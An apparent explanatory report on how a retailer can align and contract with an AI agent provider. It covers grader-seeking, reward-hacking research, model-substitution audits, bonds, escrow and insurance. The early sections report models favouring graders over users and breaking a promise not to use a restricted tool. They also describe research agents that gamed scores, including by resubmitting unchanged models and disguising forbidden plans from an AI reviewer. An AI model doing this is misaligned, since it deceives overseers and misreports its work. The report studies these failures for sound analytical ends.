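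Models may not accept claims made in a prompt, so the researchers changed beliefs by training two copies of the same model on fake articles and textbooks they had written, with opposite claims for each copy. One copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while users prefer the ordinary way. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy used the compact form 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 percentage points. A model that followed the user would produce a negative gap.

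They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that left out safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, whether the grader was compared with the user or with OpenAI's leadership. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish the task only by using it. Whether the model kept its promise depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded in the late version, and much less in the early one.

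Learning to cheat may also make a model attend more to its grader in unrelated matters. Redwood Research trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, to reward-hack. The gap on coding style was 86 points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's view that this model learned to reward-hack less thoroughly.

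These results don't show that models want reward in Turner's sense, because a model can follow a grader's preferences without choosing reward over a finished task. Safety training might also have changed the late version's behaviour before release. But under either definition, a company that relies on test results has a problem, because a model that refuses false claims because it thinks its refusals are being graded may stop refusing them when it thinks they aren't.

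### Training the failures out

Developers can also measure reward hacking and try to train it away. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each of ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

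The scoring partly addressed the multitask problem. For each of three to five tests, it measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method closed. It then combined these shares using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. When they let the agents optimise only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

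With several tests, the top-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also reduced the failures in almost all of the longer simulated conversations, and still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it raised that model's score to 65% on a combined audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

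The agents looking for ways to fix reward hacking and other failures sometimes cheated too. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others it copied the format of the tests into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewer wouldn't recognize it, and some attempts combined these tricks. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

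This is good evidence that training can reduce a known failure if someone can measure it in several ways. It is weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought to test for, and Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may only teach a model what its graders currently reward. In the Opus trial, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested, which should reduce this risk.

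For the refund desk, the provider would need its own tests of whether the model pays false claims. The provider should vary the products, the excuses and the customers' tone across these tests, and keep some of the tests out of training.

### Whose objectives?

The party that chooses the score largely decides whom the model serves. The developer selects the tasks and writes the guidance for the people who compare replies. The provider may train the model further on data from its customers. The retailer is the principal, but it often contributes only written instructions. If the provider uses the satisfaction survey, the shoppers supply the score, and the retailer pays for software trained on what shoppers want.

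A provider with many customers also has to decide how much weight to give each one in training. Suppose 40 shops accept returns for 30 days and ten accept them for 60. A model trained on all their past decisions, but not on their policies, would learn to refuse most claims made on day 45, and the ten shops with the longer window would have to rely on instructions to correct this. Including each shop's policy in the training cases would be better, because the model could then learn to apply whichever policy it is given.

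That solution isn't available when the parties want incompatible things from the same decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result from welfare economics that no coherent measure of the general good can rest only on what each person wants for themselves, so somebody has to judge which values to pursue, and the system won't match some people's values. They add that markets give little weight to people who start with little. The shopper with a disputed $60 claim has no contract with the developer or the provider, and so depends for protection on the retailer, the law or the developer's own rules.

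Developers generally try to train models to put the developer's rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's requests. This ranking helps only if the training scores reward following it. In the o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues tested, the model showed little consistent preference between the user and OpenAI's leadership, while the grader's influence relative to both tended to grow. So a company can publish a sensible order of priority and still train a model that prioritizes whatever produces the score.

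The retailer can test for this by rerunning claims with one change, as with the postcode. It could take 200 invalid claims and add a remark that the customer is about to fill in the satisfaction survey. If refusals fell from 95% to 70%, the model would be putting the rating ahead of the retailer's policy. If refusals didn't change, that would be weaker evidence, because the model might have recognised the remark as a test.

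## Paying the provider for results

If the retailer finds that its AI agent puts customer ratings ahead of the refund policy, it has to rely on the provider to fix the fault. The provider will fix it if that pays better than leaving it alone, but the usual fee arrangements reward conduct that the retailer can't see.

### What the provider can hide

A provider on a flat monthly fee keeps whatever it saves on computing. It could send refund requests to a cheaper model, or have the same model do less work, for example by cutting its reasoning short or leaving the courier's photo unopened. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, give the example of a provider that uses a large model for 95% of requests and a smaller one for the rest. Since even a good model's answers vary, customers would probably attribute the bad ones to chance.

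Companies that sell direct access to a model usually charge by the token. This does not prevent substitution, because the customer pays the advertised model's price for every token the cheaper one produces. It also rewards the provider for reporting more tokens. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. If a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. Publishing the model's probability for each token would make unlikely divisions look suspicious, but they wrote a program that found longer divisions that were still plausible, and it brought in more than it cost to run. They show that the only way to remove the incentive to over-report tokens is to set each token's price in proportion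 to its number of characters.

That works for text the customer can count. Many models also produce reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of one request with 2,624 such tokens. A provider could add made-up tokens to the total. It could also tell the model to think in as many steps as possible, which *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) classes as another form of token inflation. An accurate count would not expose this padding, because the model did produce the tokens. *CoIn* (2025) proposes a trusted outside auditor to verify the hidden tokens, although the auditor can't read the reasoning directly either.

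The retailer can avoid the problem by paying a fixed price per refund decision, but then the provider again gains by spending less on each decision.

### Detecting a cheaper model

The retailer could name the model in the contract and test whether the provider uses it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several such tests in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer, and a provider could often change the answer with a line in the prompt. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a compressed copy, which costs less to run because it stores the parameters less precisely. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although the same method had told different models apart about 98% of the time in earlier work. A provider could also recognise test questions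 and send only those to the genuine model. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens gave stronger evidence, but not all providers disclose them. Hardware that certifies which model is running might be better still, if providers adopted it.

Some evidence suggests that substitution happens. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers of well-known models. They compared replies from 24 of the resellers' services with the known patterns of the models the services claimed to offer. Eleven failed the comparison, and three more differed substantially from the official version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google, but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed comparison can't prove which model was running or that the seller meant to deceive. Most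 of the resellers they identified were individuals with no verifiable identity, so these figures are a poor guide to how an established provider with a contract to lose would behave.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive test for whether a provider has substituted another model for the one it claims to run. Honest providers use different settings, which change how a model words its replies, so a difference in wording alone is weak evidence of substitution. The auditor therefore runs a copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. After correcting for any shift that affects all the replies together, the auditor counts those that are still very surprising. The test used 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at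 least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups, and it wrongly flagged each honest service at most 6.9% of the time. An earlier method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected nothing in TokenRhythm's comparison. But *API-TAIL* almost always missed the substitution in one setup, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, even when that release wrote a quarter of the replies.

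The retailer would struggle to use this test, which requires a copy of the model's parameters and the text that went into the model. Developers of closed models don't release the parameters, and the provider adds instructions and records to the text that the retailer may not see. In any case, the retailer has no reason to object to a cheaper model that makes no more mistakes, and the agreed model could still do poor work, so the retailer may do better to base the fee on the decisions themselves.

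### Deducting for errors

Suppose a cheaper model would save the provider $3,000 a month but raise the error rate from 2% to 5%. The 300 extra errors would cost the retailer $18,000. To prevent this, the retailer has employees check a random 10% of decisions and deducts $100 from the fee for each error they find.

| Per month | Better model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 200 | 500 |
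| Retailer's loss before corrections | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| Errors found in 1,000 checks | 20 | 50 |
| Deductions | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Provider's saving on computing | $0 | $3,000 |
| Provider's gain or loss | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |

The provider no longer gains by switching, and with a slightly larger deduction it would lose. By Becker's rule, the deduction has to exceed

saving / (share checked × extra errors) = $3,000 / (0.10 × 300) = $100.

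An honest provider still loses $2,000 a month because even the better model makes mistakes. It won't accept the contract unless the fee rises by that much. On average this costs the retailer nothing, since the $2,000 comes back as deductions. But checking costs $4,000, or $2,800 if employees find the 20 errors in time to correct them. In that case, the retailer pays $2,800 to prevent a possible loss of $18,000, which is worthwhile if it thinks there is more than about a 16% chance that the provider would otherwise switch.

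As with Becker's fines, checking less and deducting more is cheaper. If employees check 2%, the deduction has to be $500 for each error found. The honest provider still loses $2,000 on average, and the net cost of checking falls to $560. But the provider's income becomes less predictable. With 1,000 checks, the number of errors found typically varies by about four from month to month, which changes the total deduction by about $400. With 200 checks, it varies by about two, which changes the total by about $1,000. A provider that dislikes risk will want a higher fee to compensate.

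*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a model in which nobody minds risk and payments can be as large as the customer likes. The customer can then always save money by checking less often and promising more after a good result, so there is no best contract. The paper describes the extreme versions of such contracts as impractical, and shows that a best contract exists if a check can only reduce the payment, as it does at the refund desk. The retailer also can't deduct more than the fee unless the provider has put up other money in advance.

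They also studied contracts in which the customer uses a cheap check to decide whether to pay for an expensive one. In an example based on question-answering data, the cheap check was the length of the answer and the expensive one was a comparison by people. The best contract had people check only the short answers, and it left the customer 14% better off than the best contract that didn't use length to choose which answers to check.

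### How much of the loss the provider should bear

The $100 deduction stops the provider from switching models, but gives it little reason to improve the one it has. Employees check one decision in ten, so each error costs the provider $10 on average. The provider will therefore pay up to $10 to prevent an error that costs the retailer $60. A $600 deduction would make the provider bear the full $60, but an honest provider would then lose $12,000 a month in deductions and need a higher fee to cover them.

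Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyse this choice. In their model, the provider receives a share α of the value of its work. It secretly picks a model and the number of tokens to spend, x, and the quality of the result is

M × (1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the best the model can do and k is how quickly it gets there. Each extra token therefore helps less than the one before. The provider spends tokens until its share of the next improvement no longer covers the cost, and it moves to the better model only when its share passes a certain threshold.

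The paper estimates M and k for pairs of small models. On one set of mathematics problems, with the larger of two Llama models costing four times as much per token, the threshold share was about 37%. By these estimates, a provider with slightly less than that share would use the smaller model and get about 47% of the answers right, while slightly more would lead it to use the larger model and get about 70% right. Raising the share from 50% to 100% would improve accuracy only from about 74% to 78%. The same pair had a threshold of 59% on a set of multiple-choice questions, so a share that is high enough for one kind of task may be too low for another.

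At the refund desk, the threshold is $3,000 / $18,000, or one-sixth. The $100 deduction puts that share of each $60 error on the provider. Adding a fixed payment, however large, doesn't change the threshold or improve the work in the theoretical model, because the provider receives the payment whichever AI model it uses.

Sreenivas and Larson also trained a simple learning algorithm to play the provider, and most of its thresholds were close to the predicted ones. This is a check on the mathematics more than evidence about how companies behave. The tasks had known answers, and the customer checked every result. Sreenivas and Larson left random checks for later work.

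### Paying for a passed test

The retailer could instead pay a bonus when the provider's work passes a test. In the statistical contracts of Saig and colleagues, an automated evaluator scores each output and the payment depends on the score. They prove that the best payment rule is a statistical test for whether the better model did the work, multiplied by a sum of money. With a simple pass or fail, the bonus has to be at least

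extra cost of the better model / (1 − chance that it fails − chance that the cheaper model passes).

If the two models pass about equally often, the bottom of this fraction is close to zero and the bonus is very large. When Saig and colleagues calculated payments for two sets of programming tasks, the easier set required the larger payment because the weaker models did nearly as well on it as the best one. They also found that a customer who didn't know the provider's exact costs had to pay about 15% more.

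The refund desk would have the same difficulty if it paid for each correct decision. The better model is right 98% of the time, compared with 95% for the cheaper one, and costs an extra 30 cents a decision. The bonus would have to be $0.30 / 0.03 = $10 for every correct decision, or $98,000 a month. It would have to be that large because a single refund decision is very weak evidence of which model made it.

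A month of decisions gives much stronger evidence of which model the provider used. Suppose the provider earns the bonus if 1,000 random checks find no more than 33 errors. The better model would fail this test about 0.3% of the time and the cheaper one would pass it about 0.6% of the time, so a monthly bonus of about $3,030 is enough. An honest provider also receives the bonus almost every month, so its income is steadier than under deductions.

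The weakness of the bonus is that the provider can profit by cheating a little. If it sends a fifth of the cases to the cheaper model, it saves $600, while its chance of missing the bonus rises to only about 7%, an expected loss of a little over $200. With the $100 deduction for each error found, the same cheating would lead to six more deductions, which would cancel the $600 saving.

### What counts as resolved

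Some companies already sell customer-service AI agents at a price per resolved case. Intercom, for example, launched its AI agent Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution, and its definition of a resolution included conversations that the customer left without asking for more help. These are easy to count but, like a high score on the satisfaction survey, they don't show that the agent made the correct decision. They can include a shopper who gives up after a wrong refusal or one who receives a refund on a false claim.

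The price also affects which cases the AI agent keeps. Suppose the retailer pays $1 per resolved case and nothing for a case the AI agent passes to an employee, who decides it correctly for $4. If the AI agent has a chance e of being wrong, keeping the case costs the retailer $1 + $60 × e on average, so the retailer would prefer an employee to decide whenever e is above 5%. Without deductions, the provider gains by keeping every case. With 10% of decisions checked and $100 deducted for each error found, it gains by keeping cases with an error chance of up to 10%. A $200 deduction would lower that limit to the retailer's preferred 5%. A $600 deduction would lower it to 1.7%, and the provider would charge for the easy cases and leave the rest to the retailer's employees.

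The contract also has to define what counts as one case. Otherwise the provider could count a request about two items as two cases, or count the same customer again when she writes back the next day. A waiting period would help with repeat messages, and the retailer could cancel the charge if a customer later disputes the decision successfully.

Each side also has a reason to argue about errors. The retailer's employees check the decisions, and the retailer gains $100 each time they mark one wrong. If the provider gets a third of the deductions cancelled, the cheaper model's extra errors cost it $2,000 a month instead of $3,000, and switching becomes profitable again. The deduction would then have to be $150 to bring the cost back to $3,000. An audit trail like the one for the lamp would settle many of these disputes, and the two companies could pay an outside reviewer to decide the others.

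The retailer should draw the sample at random, after the AI agent has decided but before any money goes out, so that neither side chooses which decisions are checked. If the retailer deducted for errors among the 500 cases its filter flags, it would find 100 errors and charge an honest provider $10,000 instead of $2,000. If the provider knew in advance which decisions employees would check, it could use its better model only for those.

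### When a flat fee is better

Paying for results takes effort, and a flat fee is sometimes the better choice. A shop with 500 refund requests a month would lose only $900 a month if its provider switched to the cheaper model. Checking 50 decisions would find one error on average with the better model and two or three with the cheaper one, so a single month's check couldn't reliably show which model the provider had used. Arguing over deductions could easily cost the shop more than the errors.

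A flat fee also makes sense when nobody can judge the result at low cost, or when the result depends mostly on things the provider doesn't control. If the courier's tracking system failed every other day, deductions would mostly punish the provider for the courier's faults, and the provider would charge more to accept a contract that included them. If the retailer cares a lot about patient explanations but can't measure them, paying only for correct decisions could make the explanations worse.

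A retailer that pays a flat fee can still ask the provider to name the model, give notice before changing it and hand over the logs. It should also keep the right to end the contract at short notice, which gives the provider some reason to do good work even though no single error affects its fee.

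## Using bonds, escrow and insurance

A retailer that pays for results can deduct only from the money it still owes. If the fee is $10,000 a month, the provider can lose at most $10,000 that month, and a provider that expects to lose the contract anyway may not care much about losing the fee. With a bond, the provider has money at risk before the work starts and still has it at risk after the last invoice.

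Gary Becker and George Stigler argued for such bonds in a 1974 article about police officers and other enforcers who take bribes. The threat of dismissal works only if the job pays better than the alternatives, and paying every officer extra is expensive. They proposed that officers pay an entrance fee roughly equal to the temptation they would face. An officer would earn interest on the fee as part of his salary and get the fee back as a pension if he retired with a clean record. Honest officers would lose nothing overall, and the government would not have to overpay them.

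### How big the bond has to be

Suppose the refund desk's provider has promised a monthly security review of the systems that hold customers' records. Skipping the reviews saves it $3,000 a month, and the retailer's auditor notices a skipped review 25% of the time. By Becker's rule for fines, a bond of size B deters the provider if

0.25 × B > $3,000,

so the bond has to be at least $12,000. The figure is the same over a longer period. A provider that skips every review will last four months on average before the auditor catches it, and by then it will have saved $12,000.

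The required bond depends heavily on the details of the audit. If the auditor checks only once a year and still has a 25% chance of noticing skipped reviews, the provider saves $36,000 between audits, and the bond has to be $144,000. With monthly audits, a $9,000 bond is enough if the provider must also hand back the $3,000 it saved when it is caught. Without that repayment, the bond has to be $15,000 if the auditor wrongly accuses an honest provider 5% of the time, because skipping a review then raises the chance of forfeiture by only 20 percentage points. An honest provider would then lose $750 a month on average and would want a higher fee to compensate.

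The bond costs the provider less than its face value. If the provider borrows at 10% and the account holding the bond pays 4%, a $12,000 bond costs $720 a year.

### Losses the provider cannot pay

A leak of customer records could cost the retailer $2 million, of which a $12,000 bond covers 0.6%. The bond can still be large enough to deter the provider from skipping reviews, as long as it outweighs what the provider gains by skipping them. Compensating the retailer in full would require someone able to pay $2 million.

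In 1986, the legal economist Steven Shavell described what he called the judgment-proof problem. A company with $500,000 loses $500,000 whether it causes $500,000 of harm or $2 million, because a court can't collect what the company doesn't have. It therefore takes only as much care as a $500,000 loss would justify.

Suppose the reviews reduce the chance of a leak from 3% to 0.5% a year. They cost $36,000 a year and prevent an expected loss of

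0.025 × $2,000,000 = $50,000,

so they are worth doing. But a provider with only $500,000 to lose reduces its own expected loss by just $12,500, and is better off skipping them. The threat of paying for a leak would be enough only if the provider had at least $1.44 million to lose.

The $12,000 bond avoids this problem because the provider forfeits it for skipping a review, whether or not any records leak. The auditor has a fair chance of noticing a skipped review, but leaks are rare even without reviews, so a bond that the provider forfeited only after a leak would have to be $1.44 million. If the retailer knows which precaution matters and can check it, it can therefore use a much smaller bond by tying it to the precaution instead of the outcome.

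The small bond provides little compensation to the retailer if the records leak anyway. Locking up $2 million to compensate the retailer would cost the provider $120,000 a year at the same interest rates, although the expected loss with reviews is only $10,000. Insurance is usually much cheaper, because one reserve can back many companies that are unlikely to need it at the same time.

### Agreeing on the terms

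The provider should post the bond because it decides whether the reviews happen. The AI agent has nothing to forfeit, and mentioning the $12,000 in its prompt would probably not change its work. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) likewise has the deployer post a bond while the AI agent holds no funds. A bond can therefore improve the AI agent's decisions only if whoever posts it knows how to improve them. The provider can carry out a security review, but it may not know how to stop its model from misreading receipts.

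The event that forfeits the bond should be something an outsider can check. "No signed review report by the last day of the month" is a better condition than "inadequate security", which the two companies could dispute. The provider could still avoid forfeiture by submitting a careless review on time, so the contract should also specify what the review must cover.

Neither company should decide whether the provider has broken the condition, since the retailer would gain $12,000 by saying yes and the provider would keep $12,000 by saying no. They could name an independent reviewer in advance and pay the reviewer the same fee whatever the decision.

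The money also has to stay in place after the contract ends. If it goes back to the provider on the last day, nothing deters the provider from skipping the final review. If a skipped review can take three months to discover, the bond should stay locked for at least three months after the service ends.

### Escrow for the fee

In escrow, a third party holds the customer's payment until somebody accepts the work. Several designs for AI agents use a smart contract as the third party. A smart contract is a program that holds money and releases it according to fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a record kept by many computers so that no single party can rewrite it.

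*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for such escrow on the Ethereum blockchain. The client deposits the price, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator named at the start either releases the money or returns it. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund, even if the provider has delivered. The evaluator's decision is final, with no procedure for disputes. The client may name itself as evaluator, and can then keep the work and refuse to pay.

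The basic standard doesn't require the provider to deposit anything, so escrow can refund a customer's payment for bad work but can't cover the damage that work causes. If the retailer paid $1 for each refund decision through this kind of escrow, it would get the dollar back for a rejected decision but still bear the $60 loss.

Crapis and colleagues suggest that evaluators on valuable jobs should have a reputation or a stake to lose. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, developers point out that an evaluator's loss has to exceed what it could gain from corruption, which is Becker and Stigler's rule. Another post about *ERC-8183* describes an evaluator project that was still on a test network and did not yet require a stake. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that World Chain, a blockchain network that verifies that users are human, has adopted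 the standard, but adoption is not evidence that the escrow reduces losses.

### Adding collateral and an underwriter

Some AI agents handle the customer's money before anyone can check the result. For these jobs, *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme called the Agentic Risk Standard. It keeps the fee in escrow and adds an underwriter, who accepts the risk of a failure in return for a premium. The underwriter can also require collateral, an asset the provider deposits and may forfeit.

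In their example, a customer wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars and agrees to a $2 fee. The underwriter charges a premium of 20 cents and asks the provider for $1 of collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the customer can claim up to the agreed limit, and the provider's dollar can go towards the cost. If the provider refuses to post the collateral, the customer can still go ahead, but without cover.

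Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. The underwriter charged its expected loss after collateral, plus a margin:

premium = chance of failure × (money involved − collateral) × (1 + margin).

When the underwriter charged no margin, customers bought cover on 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter went bankrupt. With a 10% margin, it stayed solvent. With a 100% margin, customers bought cover on only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. These results assume the underwriter estimated each risk perfectly. In another run, it mistook every risk for a safe one, attracted far more customers and lost almost 50 times as much as it had at a fair price.

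The simulation is useful for seeing how price, cover and solvency trade off, but Hua, Peng and colleagues did not calibrate it to real transactions, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The losses leave out the premiums customers paid, which makes customers look better off than they were. Each provider's chance of failure was fixed in advance, so more collateral could not make anyone more careful. It reduced failures only by stopping some of the riskier jobs from going ahead.

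### Bonds for damage that an agent can partly undo

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a design that reverses what it can of an AI agent's mistake and compensates for remaining harm from a bond posted by the agent's operator. If an agent deletes too many rows from a database, for example, software first restores what it can from a backup. A formula agreed in advance then sets a payment of up to $1,000 for the rows still missing and the downtime, and the payment comes out of the operator's $10,000 bond. The amount is easier to agree on because the recovery has already established what is still missing.

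The design excludes data leaks and irreversible money transfers because nobody can undo them or reliably limit the loss beforehand. It could therefore cover damage to the retailer's order database, but not the $2 million leak.

In tests with artificial faults, the design cut uncompensated harm by 49.8%, give or take 12.6 percentage points, compared with permission checks and local recovery alone. In one run that Bindschaedler and colleagues report in detail, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. The bond paid for 1,198 units of that reduction, and the system prevented the other 1,332 by allowing fewer risky actions.

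Ordinary escrow run by one company, with the same payment rules, produced exactly the same reduction. The advantage of the blockchain version is that the operator can't refuse to release the money. This matters if the two sides don't trust each other or anyone else to hold it. A retailer and a provider that already share a bank and a legal system could probably use an ordinary escrow account.

The tests also showed that losses rose to about five times their normal level when nobody challenged inflated claims, and that a bond ten times the size of the largest payment could cover eight simultaneous failures but not 16. Bindschaedler and colleagues have put the contracts on a public test network, where no real money is at stake.

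### Promises that a program can check

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the provider writes its promises as rules that a program can check, such as "no payment above $100 without approval". The provider deposits money in a smart contract to back each promise. As the AI agent works, software logs its tool calls and sends the user signed fingerprints of the log, so that the provider can't alter it later. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and posts a small bond. An independent verifier checks the log against the rule. If the provider doesn't, within three days, produce a log that matches the fingerprints, the user wins.

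Despite the name, this is closer to a bond than to insurance, because the provider pays for its own failures. It pays a fixed sum for each broken promise, which may be more or less than the user lost.

In tests on recorded runs from three sets of agent tasks, the rules detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained any. Better logging raised this to 79.8%. The rules also flagged about 7% of runs without a violation. Detection was above 90% for attacks planted by the testers, though some of those rules named the exact link the attacker used, which a provider would not know in advance. But on airline and retail customer service, the closest match to the refund desk, the rules detected only 18% of the violating runs with the original logs and 60% with the better ones.

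Most of that improvement came from recording customers' permission as a separate field. If a customer agrees to a replacement in the middle of a long message, a simple program can't identify what she agreed to. A retailer that wants a bond of this kind should therefore decide what its AI agent must record before it decides how large the bond should be.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues used the system to settle 16 test claims on a live blockchain, where recording a session cost less than a cent. They have not tested it with paying customers or worked out how large the payments should be. Paying users for violations may also encourage some of them to trick the AI agent into committing one. A dishonest provider could do the same in its own sessions and empty the fund before real customers could claim.

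### An insurer that posts the bond

A provider that can't spare the money for a bond could have an insurer post it. Hu and Chen (2025) propose this in *Insured Agents*, with the insurer charging the provider a premium and receiving access to the AI agent's private logs. If the insurer refuses a user's claim, both sides post a further deposit and a verifier decides. The insurer has a reason to watch the AI agent closely because it pays for the agent's failures.

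Hu and Chen prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium under certain conditions, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone. Two of the conditions are

insurer's deposit ≥ user's loss

provider's deposit + value of its future business > gain from misconduct.

The insurer's deposit appears only in the first condition. Even a $2 million deposit from the insurer would not deter the provider, which is deterred by its own deposit and by the customers it would lose.

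The proof assumes that misconduct is always detected and that the verifier never makes a mistake. If the retailer notices a skipped review only 25% of the time, the left side of the second condition has to reach $12,000 instead of $3,000. A provider that expects $10,000 of profit from future business would then need to deposit another $2,000. Hu and Chen offer a design and a proof, but no working system or test. They list several unsolved problems, including greater risk-taking by insured AI agents, collusion between insurers and the agents they cover, and failures shared by many agents.

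### Who is liable today

Without a bond or insurance, the retailer has to rely on the law and its contract. Ordinary contract and negligence law still apply to the companies involved, so Fortune (2026) went too far when it wrote in April that nobody currently has to repay a customer whose AI agent loses money on a bad trade. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) more carefully describes losses caused by AI agents as "not clearly assigned, priced, or transferred".

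Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue, for example, that somebody else was partly at fault. If a shopper sued the retailer over a leak, the retailer couldn't use the AI agent's autonomy as a defence, but it could argue that the provider was partly at fault.

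The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the destruction or corruption of personal files, so the retailer could not use it to recover $60 for a wrong refund. Customers could not claim for a leak of their records alone, because the directive leaves breaches of privacy to other laws. The AI Agent Accountability Act is still a proposal, so the retailer can't rely on it.

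Between companies, the contract usually matters more, and it often favours the provider. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues report that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the refund desk's provider had the same cap and charged $10,000 a month, the retailer could recover at most $120,000 of its $2 million loss. Some providers pay more out of goodwill, but a retailer can't rely on that. When a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database in 2025, the chief executive publicly promised a refund.

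A cap also limits what the retailer gets from the provider's insurance. Liability insurance normally pays what the insured company legally owes, so a $2 million policy would pay only $120,000 if that was all the provider owed. The retailer should ask the provider to raise the cap to the policy's limit, or buy its own policy to cover its losses directly.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Many companies may have some insurance against the risks from AI agents without knowing it. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that ordinary business policies currently cover much of this risk at prices that do not reflect it. Insurers call this silent coverage. A cyber policy might pay for a leak of customer records because it does not distinguish an AI agent's mistake from an employee's.

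That may not last. Afroze reports in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that large insurers, including AIG and W.R. Berkley, are moving to exclude AI-related liabilities from standard corporate policies. Specialised policies exist, but Afroze describes them as early and not widely available. The retailer should ask its insurer to state in writing whether its policy covers the refund desk, preferably before renewal, when an exclusion is most likely to appear.

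Klaimee, a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, says it sets its prices from public data, 30 questions about how a company manages the agent, and more than 100 attempts to make the agent fail. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, similarly links insurance to certification. Tests like these could reveal an agent that is easy to trick, but they are a weak basis for pricing rare events. Even if an agent passes all of 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could be about 3%. For a leak that costs $2 million, a fair annual premium would be $60,000 if the chance of a leak is 3% a year, but $10,000 if it is 0.5%.

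Insurers usually settle such questions with records of past claims. These hardly exist for AI agents, and the product may change before enough claims come in. GovAI thinks insurers could offer explicit cover for AI with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates on collecting incident data, setting standards and modelling catastrophes. For the worst cases, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, it suggests special arrangements that might include government support and a fund shared by AI developers.

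### When insurance weakens care

Insurance can also make a leak more likely, because a provider whose insurer pays for the whole leak has less reason to do the security reviews. The table gives the provider's expected yearly cost with and without the $36,000 of reviews. The figures are based on the assumptions that insurers charge exactly the expected loss and that an insurer that doesn't check for reviews expects none.

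| Provider's position | With reviews | Without reviews | Cheaper for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, can pay $2 million | $46,000 | $60,000 | Do the reviews |
| Uninsured, has $500,000 | $38,500 | $15,000 | Skip them |
| Fully insured, insurer doesn't check | $96,000 | $60,000 | Skip them |
| Fully insured, insurer checks and adjusts the premium | $46,000 | $60,000 | Do the reviews |

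The provider with $500,000 wouldn't choose to insure itself fully, because going without reviews or insurance costs it $15,000 a year and the cheapest insured option costs $46,000. Shavell also pointed out that companies with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium pays for losses they would never bear. The retailer would have to require the policy in the contract and expect to pay a higher fee for it.

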